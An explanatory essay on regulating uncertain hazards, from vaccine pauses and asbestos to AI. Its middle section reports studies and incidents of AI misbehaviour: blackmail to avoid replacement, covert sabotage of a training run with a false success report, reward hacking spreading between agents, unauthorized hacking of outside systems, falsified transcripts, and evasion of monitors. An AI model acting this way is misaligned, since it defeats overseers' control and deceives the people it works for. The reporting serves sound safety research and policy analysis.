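Critics of vaccine suspensions often warn that a pause will frighten people away from vaccination, even if the vaccine proves safe. Many European countries took that risk in March 2021, when they stopped using AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. The EMA had counted 30 reports among about 5 million recipients. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the EMA declared that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of the countries resumed within about a week of stopping.

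*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in vaccination rates in 19 countries that paused and then resumed use of the vaccine with those in nine that did not pause, allowing for differences in vaccine supply. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the share with two doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

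The pauses may still have had an effect. The *p*-value for first doses implies a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a substantial fall. People in the nine comparison countries also heard the news about clots, so comparing against them may have hidden some of the damage to confidence. During the pause, more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy considered the vaccine unsafe than safe. But *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research that some people in Italy switched to Pfizer's vaccine, so a loss of confidence in one product did not necessarily reduce vaccination overall.

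The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021 because of six reports of a rare clot in the brain, as *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* recounts. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, which surveyed Americans before, during and after the pause, concluded that it was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was already rising before the pause, kept rising during it and then levelled off.

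Both vaccines did turn out to cause a rare clotting disorder. The evidence suggests that a pause of a week or two for a real hazard does little damage to public confidence, at least if other vaccines are available. The evidence is much weaker for a suspension lasting months, partly because Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the AstraZeneca vaccine.

### Lost benefits and similar replacements

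Some losses from a restriction are harder to see than lawsuits. After the false alarm over irradiated bacon in 1968, the FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation until the early 1980s. Hansen and Tickner cite an official estimate that irradiating 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year by killing bacteria that cause food poisoning. They doubt that consumers lost much, because better hygiene could have achieved the same result and many people did not want irradiated food. But the long gap in approvals weakens their suggestion that regulators can quickly catch unnecessary restrictions.

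A restriction can also lead manufacturers to switch to a chemical with the same problem. Bisphenol A (BPA), used in hard plastics and food-can linings, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. As governments restricted it and customers avoided it, many manufacturers switched to similar chemicals such as bisphenol S. Rochester and Bolden's review of the laboratory evidence, *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), found that these replacements were about as hormonally active as BPA.

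A harmful replacement reduces *e* in the decision rule. If it does three quarters as much harm as the original, even a complete ban prevents only a quarter of the harm, and the rate needed to justify the ban is four times as high. A regulator can instead restrict a whole family of chemicals, but may then remove harmless ones too. In December 2024 the European Union banned BPA from most materials that touch food, along with other bisphenols that it had officially classified as hazardous. The ban does not cover bisphenols that nobody has tested.

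### The price of waiting on asbestos

Asbestos is one of the few hazards for which someone has estimated the damage done by delay. By 1965 doctors had good reason to suspect, but had not proved, that it caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of ignored warnings cites a Dutch calculation (Heerings, 1999) that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and saved about €19 billion in compensation and the cost of removing asbestos from buildings.

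Each year of that 28-year delay therefore led to about 1,200 victims and nearly €700 million in costs. Even someone who put the chance of a real hazard at only 30% in 1965 should have expected waiting to lead to about 10,000 victims. The calculation does not appear to subtract the cost of using other materials, and some substitutes might have been worse at preventing fires. It also relies on a rate of harm that nobody could have known in 1965, because mesothelioma often appears 30 or 40 years after exposure.

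The swine flu campaign cost far less than the failure to act on asbestos, but that does not mean false alarms are generally cheaper, because asbestos is among the worst known failures to act. A fair comparison would also have to include beneficial products that never reached the market, whose value is very hard to estimate.

### Whether governments lift temporary restrictions

The case for provisional restriction depends on governments lifting restrictions they no longer need. If they rarely do, the harm from a provisional restriction is closer to that of a permanent ban. No one seems to have systematically counted how provisional safety measures end, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

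The Covid-19 vaccine pauses are the most encouraging examples. Of the 21 European countries in Jain and Lorgelly's original sample that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, 19 resumed using it. However, 12 of the 28 countries in their final sample later restricted it to older people. Denmark and Norway had other vaccines to offer, so they lost less by continuing the suspension. The United States resumed using the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after ten days. According to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, the CDC's advisers first compared the hospital stays and deaths that the vaccine could prevent over six months with the clotting cases it would cause.

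These pauses were unusually easy to lift. Covid-19 was killing people every day, governments already had the doses, and expert committees reported within days. RotaShield, by contrast, never returned to use. When American officials halted the swine flu campaign in December 1976, there was no epidemic to make them restart it. In February 1977 the government resumed flu vaccination for people at high risk, but with a vaccine against a different strain.

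Temporary measures that keep a product on sale can persist too. Congress first blocked the saccharin ban for 18 months to allow time for research, then kept renewing the delay for two decades. Consumers wanted the sweetener, so Congress would have had the same incentive to renew the delay even if the research had never cleared saccharin.

An expiry date does not remove that incentive, but tying the limit to the evidence may. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, under their model's assumptions, a limit that moves with new information is the only policy that both protects against the worst case and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it.

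## What tests, incidents and usage data show about AI misalignment

With AI systems, it is easy to confuse the chance that a hazard is real with how often the harm occurs. Laboratory tests and incidents now leave little doubt that these systems can act in several misaligned ways. Measuring how often they do so requires counting the behaviour in a known number of ordinary sessions, which few people have done.

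Most of the evidence concerns agents, AI models that use tools such as email or a programming environment to carry out tasks, often without a person approving each step.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known test is in *Agentic misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal and would replace Alex later that day, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

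The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted the runs in which it tried to blackmail Kyle. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

Some models also misbehaved when they faced only the threat of replacement or only the conflict of goals. No model misbehaved when the scenario contained neither, which indicates that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail and that access to the emails alone was not enough.

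The researchers deliberately removed the alternatives, so the percentages are not deployment rates. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. In this respect, the study resembles an animal bioassay at the highest tolerable dose. Anthropic noted that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, and in 2025 it knew of no case of this behavior in real use.

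A result that shows no misaligned behavior depends just as much on the test. Llama 4 Maverick never used blackmail with the original prompt, but it did in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to the prompt.

### Secret sabotage in 2026

Developers publish safety test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic has reported in its recent cards that newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues searched for new scenarios in which leading models would still fail (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

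In one test, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company objects to a training experiment, and the project leader overrules it. In the clearest run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training would finish normally but have no effect. It reported success and admitted the change only when the project leader asked about it directly.

Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models never did so in their 200 combined runs. Many more agents blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did this in 13 of its 20 runs.

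Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, even in a single scenario. The 95% range for Gemini's covert sabotage is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also refined the scenario using only some of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that other models might have done well because nobody had found the version of the scenario that would make them fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test, so it might behave differently outside a test.

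Another scenario shows how two agencies with different definitions of misalignment could get very different rates from the same transcripts. GPT-5.5 helped the fictional founder of a failing company send investors a misleading figure, then disguised a $35,000 payment to him in the company's records. The agent did what its user asked, so this was harmful obedience rather than misalignment with the user. In a different run, the same model passed information from the founder's files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Some people would consider the second response admirable, but the user had plainly rejected it.

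### Cheating that spreads between agents

Tests on a single agent can miss behaviour that depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the experiments by recording the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that fit a theory.

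Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so an honest agent could submit its code anyway or report the fault. An agent could also violate its instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

The table shows how often one model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated in different conditions. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

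| Condition | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record with no accepted cheat | 44% |
| Record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
| Record with three accepted cheats | 100% |
| Record with a cheat that an audit had later rejected | 68% |

The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same. In two other OpenAI models, cheating also rose at each step as the number of accepted cheats went from none to one to three, much like a dose-response relationship. Part of the effect came from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that received this sentence but saw no teammate's work, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

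Rejecting the cheats provided limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

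Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, it probably fails to report the test in less than about 3.6% of such runs. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so even the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

These experiments are strong evidence that one agent's cheating can cause others to cheat. They do not show how often this happens at work, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

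### The comparison with ape language

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have questioned how much experiments like these prove. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

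In an early ape study, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm for the ape studies collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, rests on vague theories and describes models as if they had human motives. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that takes the chance may simply be following an emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues say they want more rigorous methods because they take the danger seriously.

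Defenders of the experiments can reply that a single clear case is enough to establish a hazard. Ordinary software never threatens to expose an affair, so a few cases are informative, just as a few cases of severe liver injury are in patients on a new drug. This reply works only if the researchers did not, in effect, ask for the behaviour, and they need controls to rule that out.

Some studies of AI misalignment include controls and quantitative results. The blackmail study included a condition with no threat and no conflict. Lynch and colleagues, whose team included a member of AISI, counted outcomes over repeated runs and published all 240 transcripts of the sabotage scenario. Vaid sometimes changed only the label on a cheat.

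Vaid also tested explanations that involve no scheming. An agent might copy a cheat because it treats the cheat's acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows it code that works. The labels made a large difference, which supports the first explanation, but most agents copied even cheats labelled as rejected, which supports the second.

The criticism therefore weakens claims about hidden goals more than it weakens the claim that models can act in ways their developers and users would reject. The reason for the behaviour still matters for predicting how often it will occur. If a model misbehaves only after an extreme instruction, it should rarely do so for users who never give one.

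### Incidents outside the simulation

By 2026 there was also evidence from real events. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is close to the coercion that Anthropic had seen only in simulations a year earlier.

A much larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains these counts:

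- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.
- About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of those took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but still joined it.

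If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, roughly 1% to 6% of the agents used the board. This figure is a poor guide to other situations because the agents did not act independently. One set up the board, and others joined when they came across it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The incident shows that agents can attack a real organization without being told to, but not how often the agents that customers use would do anything similar.

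Press accounts of the incident illustrate the complaint about attributing human motives to AI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said that the agents "sacrificed their own". METR wrote more plainly that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that provided information for the group.

METR acknowledged that its data left out a small part of the activity. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so an investigator who depends on such records could miss misbehaviour.

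### One in five or one in 120 million

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

A similar incident occurred when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models were off.

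Anthropic and AISI both know how many transcripts or runs they examined, so it is possible to calculate rates.

| Cases | Transcripts or runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 AISI tests of Mythos 5 | About 1 in 5 |
| 3 incidents | 141,000 security-test transcripts in Anthropic's first search | About 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in its wider search | About 1 in 120 million |

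The last figure looks reassuring mainly because Anthropic's wider search included training environments, many kinds of evaluation and other records. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and a model that cannot reach the internet cannot break into anyone's system. AISI's figure comes from one powerful model on a hacking task. Neither figure is a rate for customers' ordinary sessions.

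Searches for incidents can also miss them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. In the wider search, the company used Claude to review everything an initial filter had flagged. Claude found no other case of similar or greater severity, though there may be milder ones.

People also dispute whether such incidents are evidence of misalignment at all. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress that the misconfiguration was to blame, rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. The misconfiguration explains why Claude could reach real systems, but leaves open whether Claude should have realized they were real and stopped.

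### Rates from real use

Users report many incidents themselves. A website called Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 of them from public posts and discussion forums under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. An AI classifier rated 121 as severe. Like the VAERS database for vaccines, the collection contains unverified suspicions. Researchers can use it to decide what to investigate, but they can't use it to estimate how common any behavior is because nobody knows how many sessions produced the reports.

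A few organizations have measured how often misaligned behavior occurs. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3, on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI detected these signs with an automated monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

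A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss deception that the reasoning does not reveal. Vaid cites experiments in which developers penalized models whenever such a monitor caught them cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. A falling rate of detected deception could therefore mean either that models are deceiving less or that their deception has become harder to see.

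*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, provides the most detailed published figures on coding agents. The study examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public dataset of developers' conversations with agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work. An AI judge looked for "overselling", which meant giving a false or misleading impression of success, and "monitor evasion", which meant weakening checks on the agent's work without permission. The judge rated cases severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences.

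| Severe behaviour | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one case of overselling, an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It deleted one test it could not get to work, then reported that the conversion was complete.

The public data contain about 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion, and Transluce's own data contain at most one. Extrapolating from the public data gives about 19,000 cases per million sessions, while extrapolating from Transluce's gives fewer than 300. The two sets of sessions may differ in tasks, models and instructions, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each one handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Behaviour like this probably has no single deployment rate, even among programmers.

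The true rates could also be higher than those in the table. Transluce designed the judge particularly to avoid false alarms about severe cases, which usually means missing some real ones. A judge that reads only transcripts is also likely to miss sabotage that looks like an ordinary programming error.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) provides some information about the harm each event does. It also used SWE-chat, and examined false or unsupported reports that the agents later admitted. Overstated success was the most common type. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded time. If each of the 18,000 cases of severe overselling expected in a million sessions took that long to fix, the total would be about 3,800 hours. The sample excluded false or unsupported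 reports that agents never admitted, which may do more damage because nobody corrects them.

These are mild harms compared with an attack on another organization. The FDA uses a ratio to estimate fatal liver injuries from abnormal blood tests. Nobody has established a similar ratio between these mild harms and such attacks, so a 2% rate of overselling cannot be converted into a rate of dangerous sabotage.

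### A million sessions without an incident

A developer may eventually be able to report that it found no cases of the most serious behaviours. But if it checked a million sessions and found none, the true rate could still be 3 in a million by the rule of three, or 3,000 cases in a billion sessions.

Even this limit assumes that the detector catches every case. If it catches only half, there would have to be six actual cases for the developer to expect to find three, so the limit doubles to 6,000 in a billion.

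The rule also holds only if sessions are independent, which may be far from true for agents that work together. Suppose the million sessions came from 1,000 groups of 1,000 agents, and a whole group tended to misbehave if one member did. The developer would effectively have only 1,000 observations, so the rate per group could be as high as 3 in 1,000. A billion sessions would then include a million groups, of which as many as 3,000 could misbehave, involving up to three million agents.

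Finally, the sessions have to resemble future ones. An agent that has behaved well on a million solvable tasks might misbehave on an impossible one, as the agents at OpenAI showed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers cannot yet estimate the risk of catastrophic harm from a measured rate, so they argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes three main claims: its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, their known misalignment should do little harm, and severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. It had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

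METR had already studied the dangers of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot project, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, three of its researchers assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

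They were much less satisfied with the evidence about misalignment itself, which they called "far from adequate" for confidently ruling misalignment out. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed the risk if it had been higher. Based on examples the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief, and the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says Anthropic's comments did not change any of METR's conclusions.

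An assurance based on a model's limited capabilities may not last long, because a more capable model could do more damage even if it misbehaved no more often than its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges in its report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, that both models' relevant capabilities and their tendency to misuse them might change suddenly as models grow.

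## Three positions on AI rules when misalignment rates are unknown

Nobody has measured how often misaligned AI systems cause serious harm in ordinary use. Even so, by December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed rules for the most powerful models, and members of the US Congress were proposing stricter ones. Supporters and critics of these rules take versions of the three positions found in the regulation of chemicals and medicines, though some have held more than one.

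They also disagree about what kind of rule to adopt. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A law that lets an agency refuse a model's release is substantive, like a ban on a food ingredient. A duty to test the model and report the results is a process rule, like a compulsory nutrition label.

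### Approval before release

On 16 September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to the leaders of the US Senate urging them to act now. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups said that the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, showed that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, make independent evaluations compulsory and leave states free to go further.

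The letter does not estimate how often such incidents happen. The signatories argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. If they are right, a government that waits for a measured rate would depend on the companies to publish it. One signatory, Public Citizen, won the 1987 court case that kept the Delaney Clause absolute.

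Senator Adam Schiff made a similar case that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called developers' loss of control over colluding agents a sign of worse to come, and recalled that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves. According to Targeted News Service, he introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals in the House of Representatives.

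| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| **Condition for release** | Government approval | Government safety standards | No binding federal standards |
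| **Can the government block a dangerous model?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. A court can apply a liability rule without knowing how common such actions are, because the company pays for each one after it happens.

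The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs gives the sponsors' reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that developers should be able to show they have done their homework before a powerful system is widely used. Her argument puts the burden of proof on the seller, as European law does for pesticides.

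Unlike the Delaney Clause, the approval system in these bills would let officials consider the severity of the behaviour, the safeguards around the model and the benefits of releasing it. A ban on any model capable of serious misalignment would have kept most leading models of 2025 off the market, because researchers could provoke blackmail in models from several developers. Officials would still need some standard for approval, and without knowing how often models are misaligned in deployment, they would have to rely heavily on judgement.

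Other legislators would ban a whole line of development. A September 2026 bill would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, usually defined as AI far more capable than people, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban would be easiest to defend if a single failure could be irreversible, since nobody could then learn from the failure and write a better rule. But the ban would remain even if researchers later found a reliable way to control such systems.

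Critics of early restriction include Winter and Bullock (2026), who warn in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight and delay benefits. They also say that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks themselves. This last objection has become weaker for misalignment, because tests and incidents have revealed specific behaviours that a rule could address, such as disabling oversight or breaking into other organizations' computers.

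In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object that some of the AI industry's strongest critics focus on slowing capability improvements as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor et al. accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they argue that both these critics and many AI executives overlook how far people and organizations determine a technology's effects on society.

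Timing is a more practical problem for supporters of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers release new models every few months, so several generations could arrive before the ordinary standards applied.

### Waiting for evidence of marginal risk

People who want more evidence before strict regulation often ask about marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what already exists. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote his complaint that discussion of these risks still rested largely on research questions and hypotheticals.

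The comparison is useful because a rate is hard to interpret on its own. If coding agents seriously exaggerate their success in 2% of sessions, a company needs to know how often human programmers do the same, and how quickly someone notices. But a marginal estimate requires two rates, so it is harder to obtain than the deployment rate, which is already missing. It is also hard to say what the existing equivalent would be for a group of agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative.

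A more moderate version comes from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 statement by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks it addresses should meet a high standard. On this view, the more a rule commits society to, the more evidence it needs. They also called for model registration, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not specify a role for regulators. A supporter could therefore oppose licensing and favour compulsory incident reports.

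California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar position when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required safety protocols for the most expensive models and forbidden their release if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Members of Congress who opposed it had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science, but he also said California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a less restrictive law, SB 53.

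Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards some risks. Developers choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others, and many work for companies that regulation would affect.

A good safety record can mislead too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had carried the same independent risk, nine successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier for drug trials. AI systems are used far more often than a space shuttle, so a clean record could be stronger evidence of their safety if somebody is checking for failures.

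Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They note that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose. Such interests do not show that the argument is wrong, though readers should know about them. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped produce a report for California that recommended more disclosure by AI companies, which does not look like an attempt to prevent all regulation.

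The statement ended with four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to different conditions. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague", since nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. A clearer version of the second position would specify what evidence would justify a restriction, who must collect it and by when. Otherwise, a government could keep asking for better evidence indefinitely.

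Kapoor and colleagues include two authors of the 2024 statement, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They favour reforming institutions now, while researchers measure the risks, and relying on many defences, of which aligning AI systems is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced.

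Resilience has a practical advantage when the rate of misbehaviour is unknown. A hospital with secure backups can recover from a faulty update or an attack by a misaligned agent or a human criminal, so its managers do not need to estimate how common each one is. Resilience helps much less against irreversible harm, which is what supporters of approval before release fear most.

### Rules that produce the missing evidence

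The third position starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Casper and colleagues think process regulation lets governments act before the risk is measured. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because a government that knows little about a danger has more to gain from registration, testing and reporting. They propose 15 objectives, grouped here by the kind of information or incentive each provides.

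| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| **Find out which systems exist** | Government AI institutes; registration of models; basic information and intended behaviour; records of computing power |
| **Examine dangers and safeguards** | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| **Learn from use** | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
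| **Make the records useful** | Access for regulators, with edited versions for the public; comparison of developers' records in court; protection for whistleblowers |

Of these, monitoring reports could help most directly to estimate the rate of misalignment in deployment, because a developer could report both the number of misaligned actions and the number of sessions it checked. Incident reports provide only a count of cases, as Yellow Card reports do for medicines. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that only the European Union required monitoring reports after release.

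The requirement to keep records also changes companies' incentives. Lawyers often advise companies not to write about dangers in internal messages, which an opponent could use in court. A company that follows this advice may avoid investigating a problem at all. If every developer must document its risks and courts can compare developers' records, a company with poor records looks careless.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections, one of which is that 15 sets of requirements would burden developers. They reply that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements, including risk assessments. This is less reassuring for small companies, but a law can exempt them by setting a threshold for computing power or cost. Such thresholds are poor measures of danger, but a mistake in a process rule usually makes some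 company do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a mistake in a substantive rule could keep a useful product off the market.

The other objection is that process rules are a slippery slope towards bans. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say that legislators would pass stricter rules because the new information had persuaded them. They argue that a democratic society does not need protection from information about the products it uses. Companies might still worry that legislators will react to an alarming incident report without asking how rare the incident is. Including the total number of sessions in the report would reduce that risk.

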